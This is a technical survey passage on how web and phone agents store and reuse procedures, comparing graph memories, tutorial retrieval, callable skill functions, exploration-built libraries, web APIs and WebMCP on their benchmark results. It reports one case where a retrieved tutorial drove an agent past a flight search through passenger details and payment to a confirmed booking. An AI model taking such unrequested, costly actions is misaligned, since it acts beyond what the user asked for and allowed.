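All the memories described so far store runs as sequences, whereas *PG-Agent* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stores them as a graph of pages. It is a graphical user interface (GUI) agent. GUI agents operate phone apps as well as websites, usually from screenshots.

Each node in the graph is a written summary of a page. Each connection contains the actions that lead from one page to the next, along with the task the user was doing. To build the graph, a model goes through recorded runs and decides after each action whether a new page has opened. Typing in a search box doesn't open one, so the system keeps that action and stores it with the next click that opens a page. When a new page looks like one already in the graph, the system reuses that page's node.

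The main advantage of this design is that it merges pages. For example, one run might go from the home page to a product and add it to the cart, while another starts at a special offer, opens the same kind of product page and saves the item to the wish list. The graph joins the two runs at the product page, so the agent can find a route from the home page to the wish list that no single run contains. PG-Agent looks up the four stored pages most like the current screen, searches up to three layers of connections from them, and gives the model a list of possible actions with the tasks they could lead to.

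The graphs are fairly compact. From 231 phone sessions with 1,983 screenshots, Chen and colleagues got 700 pages and 940 connections.

On new Mind2Web tasks from familiar sites, PG-Agent got 52.9% of steps right, while its backbone model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got 26.2% on its own. Most of that gain came from dividing the work between four separate prompts for planning, observing the screen, choosing a sub-task and picking the action. With those prompts and no graph, PG-Agent scored 50.2%, so the graph added 2.7 points. The graph added 1.1 points on new websites and 2.9 in new subject areas. Building it from all the training runs instead of a small sample changed the scores by at most 1.3 points in either direction.

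### Guidance from tutorials

People have already written instructions for many routines, so an agent doesn't have to learn them all from its own runs. For *Retrieval-augmented GUI Agents with Generative Guidelines*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.6 million tutorials from the web, including WikiHow articles. Their system, RAG-GUI, stores the tutorials themselves and writes new guidance from them at every step.

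For each task, the system retrieves three tutorials. A small vision-language model receives each tutorial along with the task, the current screen and the actions so far. It classifies the tutorial as relevant or not and, if relevant, writes a short summary for the agent's next move. Xu and colleagues first trained this model on examples from GPT-4.1-mini. They then sampled several versions of its guidance and trained it further on those that led the agent to the correct action.

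The main test was AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in phone apps. The success rate rose from 22.0% to 35.3% with a 7-billion-parameter agent, and from 35.0% to 45.7% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Pasting the raw tutorials into the prompt gave only 22.4% and 37.5%. Summaries written by an untrained copy of the small model brought the smaller agent to 27.5%, so rewriting the tutorials helped even without training, but training the model that rewrote them added a larger gain.

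Some of this benefit may come from the trained model itself rather than the tutorials, since it takes the screen as input and has learned to write whatever advice leads to the right action. Running it with an empty or irrelevant tutorial would show how much the stored text contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The paper's worked example also shows the risk that a retrieved tutorial will take an agent beyond the user's request. The user wants only to search for a flight on a particular app, but the retrieved tutorial appears to come from a different travel company and covers the whole booking process. The guidance fills in the correct cities and date, but then continues through passenger details and payment until the agent has confirmed the trip.

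*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026), which presents a rival method, criticises RAG-GUI for discarding the tutorials' images, not publishing its code or tutorials, and never being compared with other agents that use tutorials. The last criticism isn't quite fair, because Xu and colleagues did test raw tutorials and included AgentTrek, a model trained on runs generated from tutorials.

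The RAG-GUI and PG-Agent results are hard to compare. Both papers use Qwen2.5-VL-72B and report step accuracy on versions of Mind2Web. For new tasks on familiar sites, the PG-Agent paper reports 26.2% for the model alone, while the RAG-GUI paper reports 51.8%, nearly as high as the complete PG-Agent's score. The prompts and the way the page is presented to the model evidently affect accuracy far more here than either memory does.

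### Rules instead of steps

Trace2Skill turns recorded runs into one skill document. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a way of tuning a model's weights, compares that approach with Trace2Skill and prints the WebArena skill document in full. The document has about 40 rules under seven headings but contains hardly any routines.

All the benchmark's websites therefore share one stored set of rules. These include reading every page of a list before counting its items, clearing a field before typing a new value, and leaving a login page that blocks the way. A second version, from the tuned model's runs, has a rule about wish lists that requires the agent to "confirm the item appears in the persistent saved view" and not to rely on a temporary confirmation message.

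The AWM workflow lacks this check, but the document doesn't explain how to find the wish list on any particular shop's site. An agent could use both, following the workflow to find the wish list and using the rules to check its work.

The test used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks from WebArena, with Qwen3.5-27B as the backbone model. The agent completed 29.5% of the tasks without a skill and 33.9% with the Trace2Skill document. The gain of about 4.5 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of 3.4 points across the three runs with the skill. Producing the document also took 70 rounds of practice, with 64 attempts in each.

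Tuning the weights without any skill text gave 36.2%. Adding a skill to the tuned model raised this only to 36.4%, possibly because the model had already learned most of what the rules contain. Zheng and colleagues take the 36.4% as evidence that the two methods combine well, but they compare it with the 33.9% for the skill document alone.

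## What changes when the stored procedure is a program the agent can call?

A callable skill replaces several of the model's decisions with a single decision to call the function. This saves work and prevents some small mistakes, but the model no longer looks at the page between steps.

### AWM's workflows as actions

Wang, Mao and colleagues tried an extension of AWM that wrapped each workflow in a function and added it to the agent's list of actions, while keeping the text version in the prompt. For example, one call to `login(username, password)` would click the username box, type the name, click the password box, type the password and press the submit button.

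With GPT-4, making AWM's workflows callable raised the share of correct steps from 45.1% to 46.4% on new Mind2Web tasks from familiar sites. The effect on whole tasks is unclear because the paper's text reports 3.2% task success for both versions, while its table lists 4.8% for ordinary AWM and 3.6% for the callable version.

The agent called a workflow in only 18.5% of the tasks, so this was a limited trial of the idea. Adding a function to the list of actions evidently doesn't mean the agent will use it.

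The paper's flight-booking example shows a more basic problem. When a user types "New York" as the departure city, the site opens a list of nearby airports. Whoever writes a `book_flight` function has to specify the airport choice in advance, without knowing which airports the list will offer. An agent following a text workflow would read the list and pick one.

The wish-list routine has the same problem at the step "open the result that matches the name". Wang, Mao and colleagues suggest letting functions read the page while they run but didn't build this.

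### How ASI writes and tests functions

Agent Skill Induction (ASI), from Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, stores skills only as callable functions. Like the online version of AWM, it starts with no skills and learns from runs that a judge model approves.

In the paper's example, the agent has to count a store's reviews that contain the word "satisfied". It opens the marketing menu, then the list of reviews, searches for the word and tells the user there are two.

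ASI first cleans this recording. It deletes any actions that caused errors, and a model shortens the reasoning for each step to one sentence. This cuts the reasoning from about 88 tokens per step to 13.

The model then writes Python functions for the parts of the run that other tasks could reuse. The prompt sets a length of two to five steps per function, although an earlier line sets a minimum of three. It also forbids code that catches errors. For the review task, the model writes `open_marketing_reviews()` and `search_reviews()`, which takes the search term as a parameter.

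To test the functions, ASI could give the agent the same task again, but the agent might solve it without calling them. The model therefore rewrites the original run so that it does call them:

```
Original run                 Rewritten run
click('Marketing')           open_marketing_reviews()
click('All Reviews')
fill(757, 'satisfied')       search_reviews(..., 'satisfied')
click('Search')
send_msg_to_user('2')        (removed)
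```

ASI removes all the primitive actions after the last function call, including the message with the answer. If that message stayed in, the agent would give the right answer on every rerun, even with two broken functions.

The system then executes the shortened run on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there. ASI adds the functions to the library if the rerun passes three checks:

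- The judge model considers the task solved.
- The run calls at least one of the new functions.
- Every function call changes something on the website.

AWM has no test like this, but a function can pass it and still be faulty. A call that opens the wrong page still changes something, and the judge can be mistaken. The test also uses the same task that produced the function, so it might miss that a search function that works for "satisfied" fails for a word with no results.

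Tasks that change the website are harder to test this way. If nobody resets the shop after the first run, the headphones are already on the wish list when the rerun begins. The judge could then approve a function that failed to add them.

Many functions fail the test. On the shopping site, ASI's functions passed in 15.6% of turns, whereas AWM added new workflows in 31.4%. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that uses the same rewrite-and-rerun method. A model judged an average of 8.8 candidate functions per successful run to be reusable, and 4.3 passed.

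### The wish list as a program

ASI learned this search function on the shopping site (the comments are added):

```
def search_product(search_box_id, query):
    click(search_box_id)          # select the search box
    fill(search_box_id, query)    # type the product name
    keyboard_press('Enter')       # run the search
```

With it, the wish-list run from the beginning becomes:

```
search_product('621', 'Sony Bluetooth headphones')
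click('1533')                     # open the matching product
click('1769')                     # press "Add to Wish List"
```

The function takes the product's name and the search box's number as parameters. Before calling it, the agent still has to find the search box on the current page and read its number. The function keeps working when the number changes because the agent, rather than a selector, locates the box. The agent also has to choose the right search result and find the wish-list button, so the program only reduces four decisions to three.

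A single function for the whole routine would save more, but it would need the numbers of the product link and the wish-list button, and neither is on the page when the agent calls the function.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes this as a structural limit of functions like ASI's. After a function's first action, the page may reload or update, which can leave the remaining numbers out of date. An agent that chooses each step separately avoids the problem because it sees the new page first. A function could have the model check the page before each step, but that would lose most of the savings.

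Li and colleagues deal with the problem by rejecting many functions in advance. Their prompt requires every element number a function needs to be visible on the current page when the agent calls the function. A function can fill in a title and a message and press "submit" if all three elements are on one form, but it can't open a menu and choose an option, because the option has no number until the menu opens.

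A function can also identify elements by name. `open_marketing_reviews()` contains the link names "Marketing" and "All Reviews", so it needs no element numbers from the agent. It should work as long as the site keeps those names.

### Results on WebArena

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared ASI with AWM and with an agent that had no skills, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three. They also gave AWM the same cleaned recordings. Li and colleagues later ran the three agents with GPT-4.1, on the 764 WebArena tasks that involve only one site:

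| Agent | Success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Steps | Success, GPT-4.1 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 32.7% | 5.6 | 28.1% | 6.0 |
| AWM | 36.3% | 5.9 | 27.7% | 5.9 |
| ASI | 40.4% | 5.0 | 32.9% | 5.2 |

With Claude, ASI's success rate was 4.1 points higher than AWM's, or about 33 more tasks out of 812. Its lead was 2.8 points on the forum, where AWM had already raised success from 36.8% to 51.9%, and 5.3 points on the shop, where AWM had added 2.2 points. On the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, ASI scored 20.8%, the same as the agent without skills.

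The GPT-4.1 results are a useful independent check on ASI because they come from researchers with a rival system. ASI still beat the agent without skills by 4.8 points, while AWM's advantage disappeared. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, ASI gained 4.2 points and AWM again scored slightly below the agent without skills. So ASI's overall gain holds up reasonably well with other models.

ASI also took fewer steps, but a function call counts as one step however many clicks it performs. The step counts therefore measure how many decisions the model made, and the browser may have performed just as many actions.

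In the GPT-4.1 runs, taking fewer steps did not reduce total token use or time. On the three sites where Li and colleagues recorded both, ASI used at least 21,900 tokens per task, compared with at least 19,700 without skills, and took about 14% longer. This is probably because writing and testing functions also requires calls to the model. A library that has stopped growing would no longer need those calls.

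### Longer tasks

Most WebArena tasks are short, which limits how many decisions a function can save. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues therefore wrote longer ones, such as adding five different products to the cart or finding the contact details of five customers. They scored each task by the share of its intermediate goals that the agent reached.

Across the five sites, the agent reached an average of 41% of these goals without skills, 59% with AWM and 80% with ASI. With ASI, it reached every goal on the shopping and map sites. The average number of steps fell from 24.5 without skills to 20.6 with AWM and 15.0 with ASI. One passage in the paper mislabels the differences in steps as percentages.

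The clearest case is a request to change the billing and shipping addresses after a move. The agent without skills wandered around the site until it reached the 50-step limit. AWM finished in 27 steps. ASI, which had functions for opening the address settings and filling in an address, finished in four.

Taking fewer steps could affect success as well as speed. If an agent made each decision correctly 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a 27-step task 25% of the time and a four-step task 81%. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the actual effect should be smaller.

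These tasks suit ASI particularly well because most of them repeat the same operation with different values. The researchers chose them to demonstrate the strengths of programs. The results show that programs help a lot with repetitive work, which is common enough in offices, but they don't measure how often users ask for such work.

### Two tasks out of 187

ASI differs from AWM in two main ways: it tests its skills, and the agent can call them. To find out which matters more, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues ran four versions on the shopping site. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) gives the number of single-site shopping tasks in WebArena as 187, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into tasks:

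| Stored skill | How the agent uses it | Success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Reads it in the prompt | 32.6% | 61 |
| Tested programs | Reads them in the prompt | 36.4% | 68 |
| Tested programs rewritten as text | Reads them in the prompt | 39.0% | 73 |
| Tested programs | Calls them as actions | 40.1% | 75 |

The last version completed 14 more tasks than the first, but 12 of those gains came before the agent could call skills. Making the skills callable added the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

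The agent completed five more tasks when the skills in its prompt were rewritten from programs into text. When the prompt contained programs, the agent often tried to call them, which failed because they weren't on its list of actions. Programs seem to be a poor format for skills that the agent can only read.

The researchers attribute the first improvement mainly to testing. Their text gives the gain as 4.2 points, although the figures in their table differ by 3.8. But ASI's functions are also shorter and more general than AWM's workflows. One AWM workflow combines searching for a product with adding it to the wish list, and another is written for gaming accessories although its steps would work for any product. The experiment has no version with untested programs, so it can't separate the benefit of testing from that of better-written skills.

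The starting score of 32.6% for untested text is also a little odd. It is exactly what the agent without skills scored on this site in the main experiment, where AWM, which also uses untested text, scored 34.8%. Measured from AWM's score, the total gain is about ten tasks, and eight of them still came before the skills became callable.

With GPT-4.1, ASI completed 29.4% of the shopping tasks and the agent without skills completed 28.9%, a difference of one task. This is another reason not to rely heavily on this one site.

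Being able to call a skill seems to matter little for whether an agent completes a short task, provided it can read a good text version of the same skill. The stronger case for callable skills is that they reduce the number of decisions the agent makes, and results on the longer tasks suggest that this eventually improves success too. The four-way comparison would be more informative if someone repeated it on those longer tasks.

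### Shortcuts on phones

Phone agents can also either read a stored procedure as text or call it as a program, and their developers usually refer to the stored programs as shortcuts. Some of these systems also record an explicit condition for when the program may run, which ASI's functions lack.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-E*, store each shortcut as a short structured record. A made-up one for searching a shop might look like this, in slightly simplified form:

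```
name:         Search_Product
arguments:    x, y, text
description:  Search the shop for a product.
precondition: The shop's app is open, and its search box
              is visible and empty.
actions:      Tap(x, y), Type(text), Enter()
```

A shortcut's precondition is an ordinary sentence, which the model that chooses the agent's actions must compare with the current screen before using the shortcut. After each task, the system uses another prompt to review the run and propose new shortcuts and written tips. Over 25 tasks with GPT-4o, the system added six shortcuts to the one that the researchers had supplied.

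A written precondition doesn't prevent misuse, because the model can misread the screen. In one run, the agent had searched Walmart's app for ribeye steak and next needed fresh oranges, but it called a search shortcut without clearing the old text. In another, it opened the list of recent apps and called a search shortcut before entering the app with the search box.

Some of the shortcuts were themselves faulty. One for finding a place on a map ended with an unnecessary tap. Another was supposed to switch to a different app and search there, but it lacked the tap that opens the app. A test run like ASI's would probably have caught the missing tap, but the extra tap might have passed, since ASI doesn't check whether every step is necessary. A shortcut for creating a note contained the exact screen position of the "Add" button, so it depended on that phone's layout.

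Human raters found that the agent met 75.1% of their criteria without learned memory and 86.9% with it. Tips probably account for much of this gain. Shortcuts made up only 14.4% of the agent's actions, compared with 12.4% when it had just the supplied shortcut. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent used no new shortcuts, its score still rose from 79.7% to 87.5%. The model that wrote the tips and shortcuts could see the upcoming tasks in the same group, which an agent in ordinary use couldn't.

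In *AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), software does part of the work of checking whether a shortcut applies. The system stores the appearance of buttons and fields from earlier runs and links them to shortcuts. When a similar element appears on the screen, the system retrieves the linked shortcut. A model then checks the description of when the shortcut applies against the current task. If the shortcut is suitable, the model fills in the values and the software performs the actions. If the conditions don't hold or something goes wrong, the agent goes back to basic taps and typing.

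In a test with GPT-4o on 50 phone tasks, shortcuts reduced the average number of steps from 9.1 to 5.7 and the number of tokens from 9,260 to 4,940. The success rate hardly changed, from 70.8% to 71.4%. The agent had a written memory of the apps' screens both with and without shortcuts, so the result resembles the last step of the ASI comparison, in that calling a routine saved a lot of work but helped the agent complete few extra tasks.

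Each of these systems has its own agent and its own tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Bench*, put shortcuts from several sources into the same phone agent and tested it on half of their 139 tasks:

| Shortcuts | Tasks completed | Calls that worked | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 189 s |
| Prepared by the researchers | 52% | 100% | 152 s |
| Generated by Mobile-Agent-E | 49% | 71% | 225 s |
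| Recordings of sub-tasks | 43% | 73% | 237 s |
| Generated, with elements located during use | 38% | 75% | 216 s |
| Recordings of whole tasks | 34% | 10% | 245 s |

Recordings of whole tasks were worse than having no shortcuts. The agent called them about three times per task, and nine out of ten calls failed. Recordings of sub-tasks worked far more often, although they didn't help the agent complete more tasks.

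The agent completed fewer tasks with shortcuts that locate elements during use than with no shortcuts. Locating elements this way should solve the problem of changing screens, and these shortcuts had the highest call success among the generated ones, but successful calls don't necessarily help the agent complete tasks.

Mobile-Agent-E's shortcuts raised success by six points, or about four tasks, but made the agent slower. Only the prepared shortcuts improved both success and speed. They also had an advantage that has little to do with who wrote them, because 70 of the 88 in the full collection are deep links, addresses that open a particular page or function inside an app directly. With a deep link to a shop's search results, the agent doesn't need to find the search box.

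## How do agents build a library of functions for a website in advance?

ASI begins with an empty library and writes functions only as tasks arrive, so the library can't help with the first task on a new site. An agent can instead explore a site before it receives any tasks and write functions for whatever the site seems to offer. Exploring takes time on every site, and the agent has to guess what users will want later, but it can practise and fail without keeping a user waiting.

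SkillWeaver and WALT both build a library of functions for a website in advance. Some websites also offer their own functions for other software to call, and on those sites the agent only has to learn to use them.

### Two meanings of "API"

Papers on this subject use "API" (application programming interface) for two things. Some mean a browser function, a program that clicks and types on the page as a person would. Others mean a web API, which lets software send requests directly to the site's server and get data back instead of a page.

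An example from *Beyond Browsing* shows the difference. The task was to count the commits (saved changes to code) that the user SaptakS had made to a project on the code-hosting site. An agent working in the browser logged in, found the list of commits and scrolled down it until its 15 steps ran out. It then answered that there were none. An agent with the site's web API needed only a few lines of code, roughly like this:

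```
commits = get("/api/a11yproject/commits")     # ask the server for the list
count(c for c in commits if c.author == "SaptakS")
```

A browser function could also do this job by opening the list and scrolling through it, without a model choosing each scroll. Unlike the request to the server, the function would depend on the layout of the page.

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, call their skills APIs but explain that they mean Python functions that control a browser.

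### How SkillWeaver explores a site

SkillWeaver gives GPT-4o 160 rounds to explore each website. In each round, the agent either practises a new skill or tests a function it already has. A new function goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot, the page's address, its accessibility tree and the existing library, and proposes a short task that would need a new function.
2. The agent attempts the task.
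3. A judge model looks at the actions, the screenshots and any changes on the site, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If it did, a model turns the run into a Python function. Software scans the code for common mistakes and asks for a new version if it finds any.
5. The system runs the function as a test, and the model debugs it. If the function has parameters, the model makes up values for them.

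The proposed tasks involve carrying out a procedure, finding a particular part of the site, or collecting information, such as every commit in a repository. For tasks that involve collecting information, the model writes the extraction code directly.

The agent starts with simple skills because it makes fewer mistakes on short tasks, and because later functions can call earlier ones. For example, a function that narrows search results calls one function to close a pop-up window and two others to apply filters.

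On live sites, Zheng and colleagues told the agent to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting other users. This precaution is sensible, but it probably leaves gaps in the library, because users often want functions that change something, such as saving a product to a wish list.

### The pill identifier

The website Drugs.com has a page that identifies a pill from the letters and numbers stamped on it. This is a condensed version of the function SkillWeaver wrote for it:

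```
identify_pill(page, imprint, color=None, shape=None)

The usage log records a successful use with the imprint "93 5510", white, oval. It also records that a search click failed because several elements matched, which led to a change to a more specific selector.

  open the Pill Identifier page
  click the link "Agree and Continue"
  type the imprint
  choose the colour and shape, if given
  click the search button
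```

The text at the top of each function describes its parameters, the state the website must be in before it runs, and what happened on earlier runs. In this example, the agent has to supply the imprint but can leave out the colour and shape.

This function depends little on the current page because it opens the right one itself. But it always clicks "Agree and Continue", so it will fail at its second line if the site remembers that a visitor has agreed and stops showing the link. SkillWeaver's selection step removes functions whose conditions don't hold, but it can't check that the link is present because nobody wrote that condition down.

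The log also records a repair to the search click. The first version matched several elements, so the model switched to a narrower selector. The new selector relies on names for the button's visual style, such as `ddc-btn-block`, whereas the earlier click looks for a link with a visible label. The repair worked, but it may stop working if the designers restyle the button.

With ASI's search function, the agent had to supply the number of the search box. `identify_pill` finds every element itself, so it can continue after a new page loads. A wish-list function written this way could search the shop, open the link containing the product's name and press "Add to Wish List" in one call. It would still go wrong if several products had nearly the same name.

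### What SkillWeaver's functions added

On WebArena, Zheng and colleagues report these success rates:

| Backbone model | Without functions | With functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |

The averages cover the 764 tasks that involve a single site, so the gains are about 55 tasks for GPT-4o and 38 for GPT-4o-mini. The absolute rates are better to use than the relative gains, which the paper reports inconsistently. GPT-4o's relative gain is 31.8% in the abstract and 39.8% in the results, and GPT-4o-mini's is 54.3% in the text and 45% in the table.

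GPT-4o-mini did better with functions that GPT-4o had written, so a library built by a strong model can help a weaker one. But GPT-4o-mini with the library still did much worse than GPT-4o without it. Its largest relative gain, 133% on the store's administration pages, was a rise in success rate from 3.3% to 7.7%, or about eight more tasks out of 182.

SteP's human-written workflows scored 33.0%. SkillWeaver did better than SteP on maps and the administration pages and worse on the other three sites.

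The live test used 57 tasks from Online-Mind2Web on four sites, and people judged the results. With functions, success rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or from 23 tasks to 32. Five of the nine extra tasks were on the drug site, three on the flight site and one on the cooking site. On the car site, the agent completed one task out of nine with or without functions. The functions got it to the right place in four of those nine tasks, but it failed at the last steps, which required close reading of the page.

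The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The researchers also picked only sites that had at least eight tasks and that their browser software could open, so the test left out sites that block automated browsers.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the agent human-made web APIs in place of its own functions. On the forum and the shop, where the web APIs were limited, the agent did about equally well with either. On the code-hosting and map sites, which have good web APIs, it did better with the APIs. Exploration seems most useful on sites whose owners haven't already provided good APIs.

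GPT-4o sometimes failed even when a suitable function was available, because it overlooked the function or gave it bad values. When asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it chose a reasonable recipe search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results.

### How WALT turns site features into tools

SkillWeaver uses a model to propose skills that might be useful. *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from features the site's designers have already built, such as searching, filtering, posting and editing. The paper calls the results tools, but each one is a stored procedure and so also a skill.

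In an example from the WALT paper, a user wants the cheapest blue kayak on a classified ads site. An ordinary agent needs more than eight actions to search, choose a category and sort the results. An agent using WALT makes one call, `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')`.

To find such features, an agent visits the main sections of the site, opening menus and hovering over buttons. It then lists possible tools, each with a starting address, the page elements involved and a goal. It demonstrates each listed feature as fully as it can, including every filter and sorting option.

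A second agent turns the demonstration into a script with four types of step: going to an address, reading content from the page, clicking or typing using stored selectors with backups, and calling a language model. The model helps with steps such as file uploads and content that loads late. On the classifieds site, only three of the nine tools needed a model for any step.

The second agent next tries to replace clicks with an address. Many sites put the search terms in the address of the results page, so a script can often go straight there (the address here is made up):

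```
Before:  type "blue kayak", press search, open the sort menu, choose "Price"
After:   go to /search?q=blue+kayak&sort=price
```

This resembles the deep links that worked well on phones. It removes several selectors that could break, but the tool now depends on the site keeping the same URL format.

Each tool also has an input schema, a machine-readable description of the values it accepts. If the site's sorting menu has three options, the schema lists those three, so software can reject any other value before the tool runs. ASI's functions don't have this check.

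Finally, a fresh agent runs the tool on a set of test inputs. A failed test might reveal a bad selector, a missing menu option, or an address that doesn't do quite the same thing as the clicks it replaced. The second agent then revises the tool, and WALT discards any tool that still fails after a fixed number of attempts. Most tools passed the first time, but a few, including the map search, took up to four attempts.

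Prabhu and colleagues summarise what they want from a tool u as a quantity to minimise:

FailRate(u) + StepCount(u) + AgenticRatio(u)

FailRate is the share of tests that fail, StepCount is the number of basic operations, and AgenticRatio is the share of steps that need a model. The formula makes more sense as a list of aims than as a score. As a score, it would treat adding one click as being as bad as going from passing every test to failing every test, because the two shares can't exceed 1.

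If a finished tool fails during a real task, WALT starts a new agent to do that part of the job by ordinary browsing.

### WALT's original results

WALT completed 50.1% of WebArena tasks and 52.9% of VisualWebArena tasks. The paper lists ASI at 40.4% and SkillWeaver at 29.8% on WebArena, but those scores came from much older models than the GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini used by WALT's agent. On the forum part of WebArena, WALT scored 48.5%, behind ASI's 54.7%, although the paper describes WALT as best or tied on every part.

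A more useful test keeps the model the same and adds only the tools. Prabhu and colleagues did this on VisualWebArena's classifieds site, which has 234 tasks:

| Model operating the browser | Success without tools | Success with tools | Steps without tools | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 55.3% | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5% | 61.5% | 8.9 | 6.5 |

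The largest gain in success rate, four percentage points, is about nine tasks. The number of steps fell more clearly, by 13% to 27%. As with ASI, the tools seem to reduce the work per task more than they raise the success rate.

WALT's automatically discovered tools alone raised success by 4.0 points, about half the 8.5-point gain from tools that the researchers had demonstrated by hand. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that automatic discovery recovers most of the benefit, but they base this on comparing the full WALT system's 64.1% with the 66.0% that GPT-5-mini scored using the hand-demonstrated tools. The full system also had a better page reader and a separate model to check whether the task was finished.

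The tools almost always worked. The agent called the search tool 262 times on the classifieds site, with very few failures. Most of the agent's remaining failures must therefore have other causes, such as choosing the wrong item or lacking a tool for an action. In one task, it had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. It found the expensive boats and recognised the water, but couldn't reliably submit the rating.

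The ICLR conference version of the paper (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a test on Online-Mind2Web. WALT found 252 tools on 139 real websites, fewer than two per site on average. The abstract gives a 20.5% improvement in success over an agent without tools, but doesn't specify whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

### Agents that use web APIs

For *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues built one agent that uses only web APIs and a hybrid agent that can also use the browser. Both call the APIs by writing Python code. The researchers used official documentation for every WebArena site except the forum, which had none, so they had GPT-4o write it from the forum's code. If a site had fewer than 100 endpoints (the operations its server accepts), the prompt included all the documentation. Otherwise, the agent saw a one-line description of each endpoint and looked up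 details as needed.

With GPT-4o, the agents achieved these success rates:

| Site | Endpoints | Browser only | Web API only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Maps | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Store administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| All tasks, including multi-site | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

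Letting agents browse as well as use the web API helped them complete about one more task on each of the first three sites. It at least doubled their success rate on the administration pages and the forum.

The browser-only score is a weak baseline because that agent was a separate program that couldn't write code. Some of the web API agent's lead may therefore come from counting and filtering with Python. SkillWeaver's agent, which also used GPT-4o but controlled the browser with Python, completed 22.6% of single-site tasks before it had any functions.

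Missing endpoints were the main problem for the agent without a browser. In a random sample of 100 tasks, Song and colleagues found that 50 were impossible with the web APIs alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50, and the solvable tasks needed only 2.1 requests on average. The shop has 556 endpoints, but none adds a product to a wish list, so even this simple routine needs the browser.

The forum originally had 18 endpoints, with none for voting on a post. The researchers wrote 13 more, modelled on Reddit's, and the web API agent's success rate rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. They could add endpoints because they ran the forum. On somebody else's site, an agent has only the endpoints that the owner provides.

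The hybrid agent used both methods in 77.7% of tasks, but it sometimes chose poorly. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, it browsed the site until it ran out of steps, although one request would have returned the answer.

### WebMCP: tools that the site publishes

With WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, the site's owner writes the tools and publishes them in the page. Polypane's *Getting started with WebMCP* (2026) describes it as developed mostly by people from Google and Microsoft, in a group at the web standards organisation W3C. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools on servers, but WebMCP tools run inside the page.

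A made-up tool for the wish list might look like this, slightly simplified:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "save-to-wish-list",
  description: "Save a product to the shopper's wish list.",
  inputSchema: { product_id: "text" },
  execute: ({ product_id }) => wishList.add(product_id)
})
```

When the agent opens the shop, the browser gives it a list of the page's tools. The agent calls one with suitable values, and the browser runs the shop's own code, with the shopper already signed in. The tool needs no selector because it doesn't have to locate a button. The agent still has to work out which product the shopper means, perhaps with a search tool from the same site.

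Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that an agent can't see a site's tools until it has opened the page. The tools also disappear when the page closes. According to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, the tools in Chrome's trial don't work in a browser running without a visible window, which rules out many automated background jobs.

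WebMCP is still an unfinished standard. On 24 November 2026, Polypane reported that only browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Chrome and Edge, supported it, and that the specification often changed between releases. Chrome planned a public trial in versions 149 to 156 and estimated general release for version 157, according to its *Intent to Experiment*. Version 156 came out in October (web.dev, *New to the web platform in October*, 2026), so the planned trial period should be nearly over. Southern's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are already building WebMCP into live products.

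Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is neutral on the proposal, and Apple opposes it. Apple's Safari team argues that if agents find a page hard to use, the site should describe its buttons and forms better in the page's code, which would also help people who use screen readers. Grigsby (2026) agrees in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. Better labels would also help learned functions, since several selectors in `identify_pill` look for an element's role and label, but they wouldn't turn a four-step routine into one call on their own.

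Apple's team also objects that nothing guarantees a tool matches its description, as quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. A shop could publish a tool called "find the cheapest" that returns sponsored products first. Buttons can mislead people in the same way, but a person watching the page is more likely to notice.

W3C's Technical Architecture Group is reviewing the proposal, and *Incubation* (2026) records a disagreement about privacy. Dominic Farolino of Google argued that agents can already put personal information into the wrong website, with or without WebMCP, so the agent's software has to provide the protection. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replied that a new part of the web platform should improve on the current situation, and that building agents into the platform before solving these problems would make things worse.

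### Coverage, speed and permission

Browser functions, web APIs and WebMCP tools differ mainly in what the agent can do and in how much the site's owner has to help:

| | Browser functions | Web APIs | WebMCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Potentially anything a user can do on the page | Operations the server accepts from outside software | Actions the owner chooses to publish |
| Where the time goes | Exploring beforehand, then loading pages | Reading documentation, then sending requests | Opening the page, then calling tools |
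| Whose access the agent uses | The signed-in user's | Often that of a separate key | The signed-in user's |
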